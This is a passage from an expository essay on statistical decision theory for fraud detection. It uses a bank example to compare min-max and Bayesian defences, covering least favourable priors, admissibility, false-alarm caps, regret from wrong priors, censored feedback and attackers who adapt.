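Under a fixed rule, the bank's expected cost is linear in $q$. It rises with $q$ if the bank guards only A, falls if the bank guards only B, and stays at 4,000 under the min-max rule.

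A Bayesian bank that knows $q$ picks the rule with the lowest line at that point. Its cost starts at 2,800 for $q=0$, rises steadily to 4,000 at $q=0.4$, stays flat until $q=0.9$ and then falls to 3,200 at $q=1$. This bank does best when all attackers are alike, since it can then guard one kind of payment and ignore the other.

This curve's maximum is 4,000, the same as the min-max guarantee. A prior over types is least favourable if it makes the expected cost of the best rule as high as possible, so here every $q$ from 0.4 to 0.9 is least favourable.

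Kempthorne (2016), in *Minimax Procedures*, presents the equality as a question of who moves first in a game between a statistician and nature. If nature must reveal the mix of types first, the statistician replies with the Bayes rule, so nature's best choice is a least favourable prior. If the statistician must reveal the rule first, nature replies with the worst type for that rule, so the statistician's best choice is the min-max rule. The minimax theorem, which Kempthorne credits to von Neumann, shows that both orders lead to the same expected loss when there are finitely many types and rules and both sides may randomise.

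Half of the theorem is easy to prove. Under any prior, the best rule's expected loss is no higher than the min-max rule's, which never exceeds its guarantee. So the curve showing the best rule's expected loss under each prior can't rise above the guarantee.

The harder half is to show that the curve reaches the min-max cost. Hult proves this in *Lecture 6* with a geometric argument, which can be drawn for the payments example because it has only two types. Each rule is a point, with its cost against thieves on one axis and its cost against burst attackers on the other. No point lies in the region where both costs are below 4,000. Since the set of points is convex, a straight line can separate it from that region. The line's slope gives a pair of weights on the two types, which form a prior when scaled to add up to 1. Under that prior no rule has an expected cost below 4,000, so the prior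 is least favourable.

In the payments example, the min-max rule sits at a corner of the plotted set, at (4,000, 4,000). Edges connect it to the rule that guards only A, at (2,800, 5,800), and the rule that guards only B, at (11,200, 3,200). The lines that touch the set at this corner without cutting into it have slopes corresponding to the priors from $q=0.4$ to $q=0.9$, so the curve has a plateau instead of a single peak.

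Hult's version of the theorem covers states of the world that don't react to the statistician, whereas attackers do react. The argument still holds because an attacker who faces a mixture of two rules has to pick one attack for both, so it gains at most the average of what it would gain against each rule separately. For example, a bank that flags every A has a cost of 3,000 against thieves, and one that flags nothing has a cost of 10,000. Flagging half of the As costs 5,500, less than the average of 6,500. If we add to the plot every point that is worse than some rule, the set is convex, and the separating line exists as before.

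The theorem depends on randomisation. The lecture notes *Decision Theory and Bayesian Methods* include an example with a commuter who doesn't know the weather.

Suppose a commuter's loss is 3 in rain and 5 in sun by car, 5 and 2 by public transport, and 8 and 0 by bicycle. Without randomising, the lowest loss the commuter can guarantee is 5. If the chance of sun is 40%, the car and public transport each have an expected loss of 3.8, and no forecast makes the best choice's expected loss higher than that. *Decision Theory and Bayesian Methods* shows that the commuter can guarantee the same expected loss of 3.8 in either weather by taking the car with probability 3/5 and public transport otherwise.

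A least favourable prior depends on the costs and the amount of data, so it isn't a forecast of who will attack. If a false alarm on B cost the bank 2.5 instead of 5, flagging B would be worthwhile with more than 20 burst attackers a day, and the plateau would start at $q=0.2$, even though the bank had learned nothing new about its attackers. Kempthorne gives a statistical example of the dependence on data. The task is to estimate the probability that a coin lands heads from $n$ tosses, and the loss is the squared error. The least favourable prior is a bell-shaped distribution around one half that narrows as $n$ grows. With 100 tosses, the min-max estimate has an expected squared error of about 0.0021 for every coin. The plain proportion of heads has an error of 0.0025 for a fair coin but only 0.0009 for a coin that lands heads one time in ten. The min-max estimate is better for nearly fair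 coins, and the range of coins for which it is better shrinks as $n$ grows.

### A least favourable prior is not enough

It might seem that the bank could find the min-max rule by computing a Bayesian defence for a least favourable prior. This can go wrong. At $q=0.4$, where every $b$ from 0 to 0.6 has the same expected cost, the worst cases differ:

| Rule | All thieves | All burst attackers | Expected cost at $q=0.4$ |
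|---|---|---|---|
| $a=0.8,\ b=0$ | 2,800 | 5,800 | 4,000 |
| $a=0.8,\ b=0.3$ | 3,400 | 4,900 | 4,000 |
| $a=0.8,\ b=0.6$ | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

All three are Bayesian defences for the same least favourable prior, but only the last guarantees 4,000. At the other end of the plateau, $q=0.9$, guarding only B ties with the min-max rule but has a worst case of 11,200. The minimax theorem implies only that *some* Bayes rule for a least favourable prior is min-max. A solver for the Bayesian problem at $q=0.4$ may return any of the tied rules, so solving the min-max problem directly is safer.

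Hult gives a test for whether a Bayes rule is min-max. If the rule's cost against every type is no higher than its expected cost under the prior, then the rule is min-max and the prior is least favourable. At $q=0.5$ the Bayesian bank sets $a=0.8$ and $b=0.6$, expects to pay 4,000, and pays 4,000 against either type, so its rule passes. Guarding only A at $q=0.4$ fails, because 5,800 is more than 4,000. Hoff (2013), in *Minimax estimation*, adds that if a min-max rule found this way is the only Bayes rule for its prior, it is also the only min-max rule. The bank's Bayes rule at $q=0.5$ is unique, so no other rule guarantees 4,000.

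The test doesn't require all types to cost the same. Suppose the list also included card testers, who send only ordinary payments and gain 5 each. A day of only card testers would cost the min-max bank 2,500. As Kempthorne shows, the prior that goes with a min-max rule gives positive probability only to the types with the highest cost, here thieves and burst attackers. The card testers get probability zero, and the min-max rule is the same as if they weren't on the list.

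### Which rules can be ruled out without a prior

A rule is inadmissible if another rule costs no more against any type of attacker and less against at least one. Otherwise it is admissible. In the payments example, the rule with $a=0.7$ and $b=0.5$ costs 4,700 against thieves and 4,200 against burst attackers, while the min-max rule costs 4,000 against both. The first rule is therefore inadmissible, and the bank can discard it whatever it believes about $q$.

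With finitely many actions and types, a rule is admissible if and only if it is a Bayes rule for some prior that gives every type a positive probability. This is the complete class theorem, as stated in *Statistical Decision Theory* (Rougier, 2015). A Bayes rule for such a prior is admissible because any rule that did as well against every type and better against one would have a lower expected cost under that prior. The proof of the converse again uses a line that touches the set of plotted points.

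So a defender who refuses to state a prior, but avoids inadmissible rules, chooses a rule that some Bayesian would also choose. The min-max bank acts like a bank that puts $q$ somewhere between 0.4 and 0.9, though this doesn't settle whether it should hold such a belief.

The requirement of positive probabilities matters because a bank that rules out some types of attacker may choose an inadmissible rule. Suppose no legitimate payment ever looked like B, so that flagging B caused no false alarms. A bank certain that all its attackers were thieves would be indifferent between flagging B and ignoring it, but ignoring it would be inadmissible. Min-max rules can have the same fault. If a third type could gain 15 from an attack that legitimate payments never resemble, a cap of 20 would not require the bank to flag it, even though flagging it would cause no false alarms. When several rules are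 min-max, at least one is admissible, but the detection formula above uses the smallest probabilities that respect the cap and may give a different one. A bank can avoid this by always flagging attacks that legitimate payments never resemble.

Admissibility is also a weak recommendation because, as Rougier warns, an admissible rule doesn't necessarily beat a given inadmissible one. Flagging every A and every B is inadmissible and costs 5,000 against either type of attacker. Guarding only A is admissible, but it costs 5,800 against burst attackers.

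These results are harder to state when there are infinitely many types. Rougier notes that the complete class theorem has extensions, but that they are highly technical. A least favourable prior may not exist either. In Kempthorne's example, the average of several noisy measurements is a min-max estimate of an unknown quantity that could be any real number. Widening the prior raises the lowest achievable expected loss towards the min-max guarantee, but no single prior reaches it. A fraud team with a finite list of types and a finite set of features doesn't have this problem.

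### Games in which nobody has a prior

The min-max program handles one player's uncertainty about the other. *Robust Game Theory* (Aghassi and Bertsimas, 2006) extends the approach to games in which any player may be unsure of the payoffs. Players in these games know only a set in which the payoffs lie, rather than sharing a probability distribution over types as in Harsanyi's model, and each chooses the strategy with the best worst case over that set.

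An older distribution-free idea, the ex post equilibrium, requires each player's strategy to be the best reply whatever the true payoffs are. This requirement is often too strong. In the payments example, no rule is best against both types of attacker, because the best rule against thieves guards only A and the best rule against burst attackers guards only B. Aghassi and Bertsimas proved that their equilibrium exists in every finite game with bounded payoff uncertainty, and that every ex post equilibrium is also one of theirs.

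### A cap on false alarms instead of a price

So far the defender has assigned a penalty to each false alarm. Many security teams instead decide how many false alarms they can handle and catch as many attacks as they can within that limit. Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson approach. Yasodharan and Loiseau, in *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games*, describe when each approach is natural. A defender who knows how likely an attack is can minimise the average error, and one who doesn't can fix the highest acceptable rate of false alarms and minimise missed attacks.

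A min-max bank also doesn't need to know the base rate to find the lowest cap $g$ that fits within a limit on false alarms. If it allows 160 false alarms a day, as many as the Bayesian bank produced, it should set $a=0.56$ and $b=0.12$, which holds every attacker to 44. The Bayesian bank used all 160 on large transfers and left burst attackers with 50.

Any limit on false alarms implies a price for each one. With a limit of 160, the bank could hold attackers to 43 by accepting ten more false alarms, which would save up to 100 a day in fraud. If it refuses, it is acting as though a false alarm cost at least 10, while in the example it costs 5. A limit can also be too generous. With 1,000 false alarms allowed, the bank would use the 600 it doesn't need for A and B on ordinary payments, at a cost of 3,000, and lower the worst-case fraud by 125.

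The cap can still let the defender assume less about the attacker. *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* (Tondi, Merhav and Barni, 2018) studies a detector that sees a sequence of $n$ symbols and decides whether it came from a normal source or a suspicious one. The detector looks only at how often each symbol occurs. An attacker can alter the sequence up to a fixed amount of distortion, either to hide a suspicious sequence or to make a normal one trigger an alarm.

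Tondi and colleagues solved two versions of this game. In the Neyman-Pearson version, the defender minimises the probability of a miss while keeping the probability of a false alarm below $e^{-n\lambda}$ even under the worst attack. In the second version, the defender minimises the probability of a miss plus $e^{an}$ times the probability of a false alarm, where the constant $a$ sets the trade-off (and is unrelated to the bank's $a$). They call this version Bayesian, but it has no prior over attacker types. It differs from the first version in weighing false alarms against misses instead of capping their probability.

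For long sequences, the attacker in both versions has a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the defender does. That strategy is to pick at random among the alterations that the distortion limit allows. The defender has a dominant strategy only in the Neyman-Pearson version.

For long sequences, the defender can use the full limit on false alarms for each frequency table separately, because the number of possible tables grows only polynomially with $n$ while the limit shrinks exponentially. Flagging sequences with one table more often barely reduces how often the defender can flag the others. The defender therefore flags every sequence as often as the limit permits, and whatever the attack, no other rule does better. The defender doesn't need to know the suspicious source to apply this rule.

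When the defender is penalised for false alarms, it should flag a sequence that is sufficiently more likely under attack than under normal behaviour. How likely the sequence is under attack depends on what the attacker does, so the defender can choose its rule by assuming that the attacker uses its dominant strategy. Tondi and colleagues call the equilibrium of this version weaker because the defender's rule is the best reply to a rational attacker but may not be the best reply to an irrational one.

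The bank can't expect the same benefit from a cap. If it can raise at most 160 false alarms, its best rule against thieves is $a=0.8$ and $b=0$, and its best rule against burst attackers is $a=0$ and $b=0.4$. Flagging more of A means flagging less of B, so the bank has no dominant rule.

The cap also doesn't change which sources the detector can tell apart. For common measures of distortion, Tondi and colleagues found that the detector fails under the same condition in both versions, when the attacker's two distortion allowances together are enough to turn one source into the other. Suppose a normal source produces ones 10% of the time and a suspicious source 30%. An attacker who can change a tenth of the symbols in either case can make both look like 20%, so in neither version can the detector make both kinds of error vanish exponentially as the sequence gets longer.

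A guarantee against every possible attack can also be more cautious than necessary. Yasodharan and Loiseau let the attacker choose the distribution its data come from, and each distribution has a cost to the attacker. If the costs are all equal, the game reduces to classical min-max testing. If one distribution has a lower cost than all the others, and all of them are far enough from normal behaviour, the defender's errors shrink at the same rate as in a test against that distribution alone. With enough data, the defender will almost certainly catch the attacker whichever distribution it uses, so the attacker has little reason to accept a higher cost for the one that is hardest to detect.

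## What does each defence cost when its assumption is wrong?

In the payments example at $q=0.1$, the min-max bank pays 4,000 a day and the Bayesian bank pays 3,100. The guarantee costs the min-max bank the extra 900 a day because it also guards B, which adds 240 false alarms a day.

The Bayesian bank runs the opposite risk. Suppose it sets its rule for $q=0.1$, but eight in ten attackers are burst attackers. It pays 5,200 a day, while the best rule for the true mix, which here is the min-max rule, would cost 4,000. The wrong prior therefore costs the bank 1,200 a day.

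| True share of burst attackers | Rule tuned to $q=0.1$ | Min-max rule | Best rule for the true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,800 | 4,000 | 2,800 |
| 0.1 | 3,100 | 4,000 | 3,100 |
| 0.4 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.8 | 5,200 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 1 | 5,800 | 4,000 | 3,200 |

The two rules break even at $q=0.4$, so with an estimate of 0.1, the true value can be nearly four times as high without changing which rule is better. If all the attackers are burst attackers, the min-max rule costs 800 more than necessary, because it guards against large transfers that no attacker sends.

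The cost of a wrong belief also depends on which type the bank overlooks. A bank that believes $q=0.95$ guards only B. If the true share is 0.8, it pays 4,800, which is 800 more than necessary. If the true share is 0.1, it pays 10,400, which is 7,300 more than necessary, because an unguarded thief takes 100 and an unguarded burst attacker takes 50.

### How large the loss from a wrong prior can be

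Let $p$ be the prior the defender assumed and $p^*$ the true mix. Let $\pi$ be the best rule for $p$, and $\pi^*$ the best rule for $p^*$. Write $L(p,\pi)=\sum_i p_i L_i(\pi)$ for the expected cost of a rule under a prior. The defender's regret is the extra cost of using $\pi$ when $p^*$ holds, and it splits into three differences:

$$\begin{aligned}L(p^*,\pi)-L(p^*,\pi^*)={}&\big[L(p^*,\pi)-L(p,\pi)\big]\\&+\big[L(p,\pi)-L(p,\pi^*)\big]\\&+\big[L(p,\pi^*)-L(p^*,\pi^*)\big].\end{aligned}$$

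The middle difference is never positive, because $\pi$ is the best rule for $p$. Each of the others compares the cost of one fixed rule under two priors. The total variation distance between two priors, $\mathrm{TV}(p,p^*)$, is the amount of probability one has to move between types to turn one prior into the other. Moving probability from one type to another changes a rule's expected cost by at most the amount moved times the rule's range, meaning the gap between its highest and lowest cost over the types. Therefore

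$$\text{regret}\ \le\ \mathrm{TV}(p,p^*)\,\big[\mathrm{range}(\pi)+\mathrm{range}(\pi^*)\big].$$

In the example, the distance between $q=0.1$ and $q=0.8$ is 0.7. The rule that guards only A costs 2,800 against thieves and 5,800 against burst attackers, so its range is 3,000. The min-max rule has a range of zero. The bound is therefore $0.7\times 3{,}000=2{,}100$, while the actual regret is 1,200. The gap of 900 is the middle difference that the bound leaves out. It is also the extra cost of using the min-max rule at $q=0.1$, so here the regret and that extra cost add up to the bound.

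False alarms cause the same loss against every type, so they don't affect the range of losses across types. That range equals the number of attacks times the gap between what the most and least successful types can gain. A wrong prior therefore has little effect on the loss from a rule that holds all types to similar gains, even if the rule is bad in other ways.

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, proved a bound of the same form for Thompson sampling, a method for repeated decisions that draws one possible state of the world from its current beliefs at each step and picks the best action for that state. If rewards lie within a range of size $B$, a wrong prior changes the total expected reward over $H$ steps by at most $2H^2\cdot\mathrm{TV}\cdot B$. With $H=1$ this is the bound above with both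 ranges equal to $B$. The differences in behaviour build up over more steps, and for the worst priors the $H^2$ growth is unavoidable.

### Why doubt about the mix may change nothing

If a bank minimises expected cost and has to choose its rule once, its choice depends only on the mean of the values of $q$ it considers possible, so uncertainty around that mean is no reason to play safe. The cost of a fixed rule is linear in $q$, so its average over those values equals its cost at their mean.

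Suppose one bank is certain that 10% of its attackers are burst attackers and the rest are thieves. Another thinks there is a 90% chance that all of its attackers are thieves and a 10% chance that all of them are burst attackers. Both should guard only A, and both expect to pay 3,100, but the second bank will actually pay either 2,800 or 5,800.

Doubt matters if it moves the mean. Suppose the bank gives weight $w$ to the possibility that it knows nothing, so that every $q$ is equally likely, and the remaining weight to its estimate of 0.1. The mean is then $0.1+0.4w$, which exceeds 0.4 only if $w$ is above 0.75. That seems to me a surprising amount of self-doubt for a bank to need before it guards B.

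Doubt also affects how much a bank would gain from learning more about its attackers. The bank that is certain that the share of burst attackers is 0.1 would gain nothing. The other bank could reduce its daily cost to 2,800 if it learned that all its attackers were thieves, or to 3,200 if it learned that they were all burst attackers. Its average cost would then be 2,840 a day, a saving of 260. A bank that wants to be more cautious when it is in doubt has to replace plain averaging, for example with a rule that also limits the worst case.

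### What changes when attacks are rare

Legitimate cases usually outnumber attacks so heavily that false alarms decide whether a detector is usable. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated the effect for a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Suppose the detector catches every intrusion. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, it can raise a false alarm on only about one innocent event in 100,000. If it raises one on every 1,000 innocent events, staff get 100 false alarms a day and two real ones, so about 2% of alarms are real. The detection rate affects this share much less. If the detector with the lower false alarm rate caught only 70% of intrusions, the share of real alarms would fall from 66% to 58%.

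Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff tolerate, but he judged from studies of power station and paper mill operators that most people would lose faith in a system if half its alarms were false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is costly when few users are hackers, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless.

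The Bayesian bank at $q=0.1$ falls far short of Axelsson's standard. Ten thieves a day send large transfers and the bank flags eight of them, along with 160 legitimate payments, so about 5% of its alarms are real. Flagging is still worthwhile because it makes the other 80 thieves take 20 each instead of 100. Axelsson's calculation leaves out this deterrence because his intruders don't react to the detector. But the bank's calculation assumes that staff keep checking alarms that are nearly always false. If they stopped, thieves would go back to large transfers.

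Both prices also depend on the number of attacks, because the false alarms from guarding B cost the same however many attacks there are. The table varies the number of attacks and keeps the 10,000 legitimate payments fixed. In both price columns, the bank believes $q=0.1$.

| Attacks per day | Price of the guarantee if $q$ is 0.1 | Price of the wrong prior if $q$ is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
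| 20 | 240 | 480 |
| 60 | 1,020 | 240 |
| 100 | 900 | 1,200 |
| 200 | 600 | 3,600 |
| 500 | 0 | 0 |

With 5 attacks a day neither bank flags anything, and with 500 both guard A and B fully. In between, the comparison can go either way. At 60 attacks the guarantee costs about four times as much as the wrong prior, and at 200 the wrong prior costs six times as much as the guarantee. The break-even moves too. Guarding B pays once there are more than 40 burst attackers, so the break-even share is two thirds at 60 attacks a day and one fifth at 200. (With 20 attacks, the min-max bank guards A half the time and ignores B, and the mistaken Bayesian bank loses money by guarding A against only four thieves.)

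### When the rule decides what the bank can see

Whether a bank can use its records to correct a wrong prior depends on how it finds out about fraud. Suppose it learns that a payment was fraudulent only by flagging and checking it. If it guards only A, it never confirms a burst attack, whatever the true $q$. The only attackers in its records are thieves, which seems to support the prior that led it to ignore B. This is called censored feedback, because the decision rule determines which cases get a label.

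*Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) treats cases without a fraud label as unknown rather than innocent. In its model, inspectors fail to record a fraud with probability $\eta$, so a case that is fraudulent with probability $p$ gets a fraud label with probability $(1-\eta)p$. The model estimates $\eta$ but assumes it is the same for every case. This assumption fails for the bank above, which misses one in five of the thieves who send A and every burst attacker who sends B.

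Insurers have the same problem, because they can establish fraud only in claims they investigate. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer that scores claims on two characteristics and has to learn the weight of each. Both true weights were 1, but the insurer started from estimates of 2 and 1. When it always investigated the most suspicious claim, it picked a claim with the highest value on both characteristics 1,000 times. Such claims reveal only the sum of the weights, so the insurer could not correct its belief that one weight was larger than the other. When it chose claims at random, in proportion to their predicted probability of fraud, it learned both weights. Revelas and colleagues have not proved that the random method always works, and they point out that a test on real data would need a sample of claims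 investigated at random.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows how a feedback loop can turn a small difference in crime rates into a near-total difference in policing. In its model, a police officer visits one of two areas each day, with probability proportional to the crimes recorded there so far, and records only the crimes found on those visits. If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run estimate of each area's share of crime is random, and its distribution depends only on the starting records. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the officer eventually visits the second area almost every day.

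Reports from victims weaken this loop but don't remove it. Suppose reports make up half the weight of the records and the crime rates are 10% and 20%. Ensign and colleagues' formula then gives the safer area about 27% of the visits, even though it has a third of the crime. Banks are better off than the police here because defrauded customers usually complain.

Complaints can be late, however. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) tested a detector of payment fraud that flagged 385 users who had no fraud label at the time. About 15 months later, the platform had deactivated all 20 users in a random sample of them, for reasons consistent with payment fraud. The sample is too small to rule out that one in ten of the others was legitimate, but a bank that had counted all 385 as false alarms would have been wrong about most of them.

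A bank can also misjudge the mix of attackers from complaints. Under the Bayesian rule at $q=0.1$, ten frauds a day look like A, ten look like B and 80 look ordinary. If the bank counts only the frauds that reveal their type, it estimates $q=0.5$ and starts guarding B unnecessarily. To estimate $q$ correctly, it has to account for the attackers' gains. Burst attackers can take 50 through B and only 20 through C, so none of them sends an ordinary payment, and the 80 ordinary-looking frauds must all come from thieves.

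A bank without complaints can get the missing information by flagging a few payments it would normally let through. If it flags 5% of B, it raises 20 false alarms a day, which cost 100. Burst attackers still prefer B, where they can expect to gain 47.5. The bank confirms about four burst attackers a day if $q=0.8$ and one every two days if $q=0.1$, so after a week it can tell the two cases apart. The false alarms cost much less than the 1,200 a day the bank would lose with a wrong prior.

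*The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* (2026) gives a general result on how often to test in apple tasting, a problem in which one action reveals the losses of both actions and the other reveals nothing. If the player tests at a rate $\kappa$ over $T$ rounds, the total regret is of order $1/\kappa+\kappa T$. The $\kappa T$ term comes from testing, and the $1/\kappa$ term comes from finding out late that the other action has become better. The best rate is about $1/\sqrt T$, or one round in a hundred over 10,000 rounds, which makes the regret grow as $\sqrt T$. No method does better by more than a constant factor.

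### Learning the mix in repeated games

Recent work on Bayesian Stackelberg games studies how fast a defender can learn which attackers it faces. Regret is the defender's extra loss over $T$ rounds compared with the best rule for the true mix of attackers. If regret grows as $\sqrt T$, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, and 100 times as many rounds produce 10 times the total regret.

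The easiest case is a defender that knows each type's payoffs and learns the attacker's type after each round. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Personnat, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple method for this case, which is to always use the rule that would have done best against the attackers seen so far. One of the paper's proofs bounds each round's loss by the total variation distance between the observed mix and the true one, the same distance as in the bound on regret above. After $t$ attackers this distance is of order $1/\sqrt t$, so the total regret over $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt T$. The paper also proves that no method can avoid growth of this order. Its model allows several attackers in each round, and $n$ attackers with $K$ possible types each have $K^n$ possible combinations of types. The defender doesn't need to estimate the probability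 of every combination, because it only has to know how well each of its own rules does. For a defender with few actions, the regret therefore grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

Learning is harder if the defender sees only the attack and never finds out which type it faced. Balcan, Bernasconi and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Nearly-Optimal Bandit Learning in Stackelberg Games with Side Information*, assuming that the defender knows the payoffs of all $K$ types. They describe each rule by its expected result against every type, as in the geometric proof of the minimax theorem. The expected result against the true mix is then a weighted sum with unknown weights, so the defender can use standard methods for learning linear functions. The regret is of order $K\sqrt T\log T$, compared with $T^{2/3}$ for the best earlier method. The defender may also see side information before each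 round, such as how crowded an airport is. The result holds even if an adversary chooses this information, as long as the types come from a fixed mix. Learning is impossible if an adversary chooses both the information and the types, or if there are infinitely many types.

Bollini and colleagues' impossibility result for defenders who see only attacks doesn't contradict Balcan and colleagues, because it drops the assumption that the defender knows the payoffs. Their proof constructs a very large number of games that differ only in the location of a tiny set of good rules. The defender sees the same thing in every game unless it tries a rule in that set, so it has to search blindly. This can't happen in the payments example, because the bank loses what attackers gain. Its expected cost changes gradually with $a$ and $b$, so a rule near the best one is nearly as good.

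When the defender learns the types, the method of Bollini and colleagues works in stages. Each stage estimates the mix, sets aside types too rare to matter at the current level of precision, learns how the others respond, and discards rules that are clearly worse than the best. The tolerated error is then halved for the next stage. Setting rare types aside is sensible when the defender is minimising expected cost, but a worst-case guarantee has to cover them.

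Roussillon and Loiseau also give an online method for their detection model, with low regret that doesn't depend on the number of possible cases.

These bounds all describe the hardest games, but the payments example is an easy one. The bank loses nothing unless its estimate falls on the wrong side of 0.4. If the true share is 0.1, an estimate from 100 attacks of known type has a standard error of 0.03, so one day of good data would be enough.

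### Whether learning pays over a few rounds

Many defenders see far fewer attacks than this bank. Simchowitz and colleagues note that over a very long run a Bayesian method recovers from almost any prior that gives the truth some probability, but that this helps little when there are only a few decisions to make. At two intrusions a day, as in Axelsson's network, a defender needs about two weeks to see 25 attacks, and even then the standard error of a type's estimated share can be as high as 0.1. If the defender identifies only one intrusion in twenty, reaching 25 takes about eight months.

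The learning results above also assume that each attacker responds to the current rule without looking ahead. An organised gang that attacks the same bank repeatedly may hide its type so that the bank keeps a rule that suits the gang. In the extreme case, a seller makes repeated offers to one patient buyer who knows what the product is worth to him, and the seller can't do better than repeat the best price for a single sale. Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, call this the No Learning Theorem and show that it is an exception. In randomly generated Stackelberg games, the probability that learning helps the leader approaches 1 as the number of types grows, if there are enough rounds and the leader has no action that is always best.

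In a security game with one guard, two targets and two equally likely types of attacker, the defender's computed average result per round rose from 0.5 with a single round to 0.562 with two and 0.588 with five. In random games with two types, the average rose from 0.90 with one round to 0.95 with three. Not all of this gain comes from learning, because a defender that announces in advance how it will react to each attack can also reward the attacker for behaving well. The experiments don't separate the two effects. The defender must also be able to make a binding promise about future rounds, which would be hard for a fraud team.

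The gains also depend on the objective. Albert and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Balseiro, Kim and Russo, in which the leader wants the best result against the worst distribution of types in a set. A fixed policy was already optimal for such a leader under two assumptions, which the Stackelberg games also satisfy. The min-max bank is in a similar position. Even if it could see clearly from its records that nine in ten attackers were thieves, it would keep guarding B and paying 900 a day too much unless it shrank the set of mixes that its guarantee covers.

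## Does the mix of attackers change when the defence does?

A defender who uses a prior over types takes the mix of attackers as fixed, regardless of the defence. In Roussillon and Loiseau's model, the base rate and the prior are both constants, and the defender's rule affects only which attack each type sends. In the payments example so far, 90 thieves and 10 burst attackers have likewise turned up each day, whatever the bank flagged.

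Real attackers may behave differently. Thieves who can't get large transfers through may take up bursts. A type that no longer earns enough may stop attacking. Attackers who know that the bank learns from its records may also act like another type, so that the bank learns something false. In all these cases the mix depends on the rule, and the expected cost becomes

$$\sum_i p_i(\pi)\,L_i(\pi),$$

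where $p_i(\pi)$ is the share of type $i$ once attackers have reacted to the rule $\pi$. As long as the number of attacks stays the same, the min-max guarantee holds however the shares react, because it covers every mix. The Bayesian bank's figure of 3,100 a day has no such protection.

### Attackers who switch method

Suppose the bank uses its Bayesian rule for $q=0.1$, with $a=0.8$ and $b=0$. A theft earns 20 and a burst earns 50. If thieves can learn to send bursts, they will all switch, and the daily cost rises from 3,100 to 5,800.

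The bank sees its records fill up with bursts, so it re-estimates $q$ as 1 and guards only B, with $a=0$ and $b=0.6$. Its cost is 3,200 at first. But a burst now earns 20 and a large transfer earns 100, so the attackers go back to theft and the cost rises to 11,200. The bank then re-estimates $q$ as 0 and guards only A, and the cycle starts again.

| Rule | Large transfer earns | Burst earns | Daily cost before attackers move | Daily cost after they move |
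|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard only A ($a=0.8,\ b=0$) | 20 | 50 | 3,100 at first, 2,800 in later rounds | 5,800 |
| Guard only B ($a=0,\ b=0.6$) | 100 | 20 | 3,200 | 11,200 |
| Guard both ($a=0.8,\ b=0.6$) | 20 | 20 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

If the four stages of the cycle last equally long, the bank pays an average of 5,750 a day, 1,750 more than it would under the min-max rule, even though each of its estimates was correct at the time.

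Attackers keep switching as long as one method earns more than the other. If large transfers and bursts both earned the same amount above 20, nobody would send an ordinary payment. Among 100 attackers, either more than 10 would then send large transfers or more than 40 would send bursts, and the bank would gain by flagging more. The cycle can therefore stop only when both methods earn 20, as they do under the min-max rule. Of the 100 attackers, 10 then send large transfers, 40 send bursts and 50 send ordinary payments. With this mix, the false alarms from flagging large transfers or bursts cost exactly as much as the flagging saves, so the bank has no reason to change its flagging either.

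A bank that averages over a long history ends up guarding against both types without knowing any of this. If it has 30 days of records at $q=0.1$, the overall share of bursts reaches 0.4 after 15 days of only bursts, and the bank starts guarding against both. Even if the attackers kept sending only bursts, the share would take another 225 days to pass 0.9, where the bank would have reason to stop guarding against A. A bank that reacts quickly to its latest data does worse here than a slow one.

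If attackers can choose their type freely after seeing the bank's rule, they will choose the type that gains them the most against it. A Bayesian bank that knew this would choose the min-max rule, so min-max over types is the equilibrium defence in this case. The bank doesn't have to be pessimistic to adopt it, only to expect that attackers will seek the largest gain. The result requires that switching is free, that the number of attacks doesn't depend on the rule, and that the bank loses what attackers gain.

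The argument fails if skill, access or motive ties attackers to a type. Someone with inside access to one kind of account may be unable to run a burst, and a spy who wants one company's files won't take up spam just because a spam filter has become lenient. If none of the 90 thieves can send bursts, the min-max bank pays 900 a day to prevent a switch they can't make.

In many real cases, probably only some attackers can switch. Suppose $M$ of the 90 thieves can. Under the Bayesian rule, each of them takes 50 instead of 20, so the day costs $3{,}100+30M$. The min-max rule costs 4,000 for any $M$, so it is better when more than 30 thieves, a third of the total, can switch.

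Thieves may also be able to switch, but at a cost. If a thief has to spend an amount $s$ on new tools or data for each burst, the bank only has to hold bursts to $20+s$. For $s$ up to 30, the best rule at $q=0.1$ is $a=0.8$ and $b=(30-s)/50$, and the day costs $4{,}000-30s$, or 3,700 at $s=10$. At $s=30$ nobody switches, and the best rule is the Bayesian one again.

### Attackers who stop coming

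Now suppose thieves can't switch but can earn 25 elsewhere for the same effort. A theft earns only 20 under $a=0.8$, so they leave. The 10 burst attackers remain, and the day costs 1,300, with 800 from false alarms and 500 from fraud.

The bank now records 160 false alarms a day on large transfers and no thefts. If it assumed the mix of attackers would stay the same, it would conclude that flagging A is a waste. With only ten burst attackers, it would flag nothing and expect a cost of 500. The thieves would then return and take 100 each, raising the day's cost to 9,500.

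The bank's best rule is to flag A with probability 0.75, which holds thefts to 25 and is just enough to keep thieves away (if a thief who is indifferent stays away). The rule costs 1,250 a day but saves 8,250 a day compared with flagging nothing. Yet it is worthless by Axelsson's test, the share of alarms that are real, because every alarm is false.

The bank also has to commit to the rule. If it flags large transfers only when the current number of thefts justifies it, flagging continues only if ten thieves a day keep coming, and the daily cost is then 1,500.

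If attackers can leave, the bank should also respond differently to those who can switch. If all 100 attackers could switch freely and earn 25 elsewhere, setting $a=0.75$ and $b=0.5$ would keep them all away for 1,750 a day. The min-max rule for a fixed 100 attacks would also keep them away, but for 2,000 a day.

### What happened when chip cards arrived

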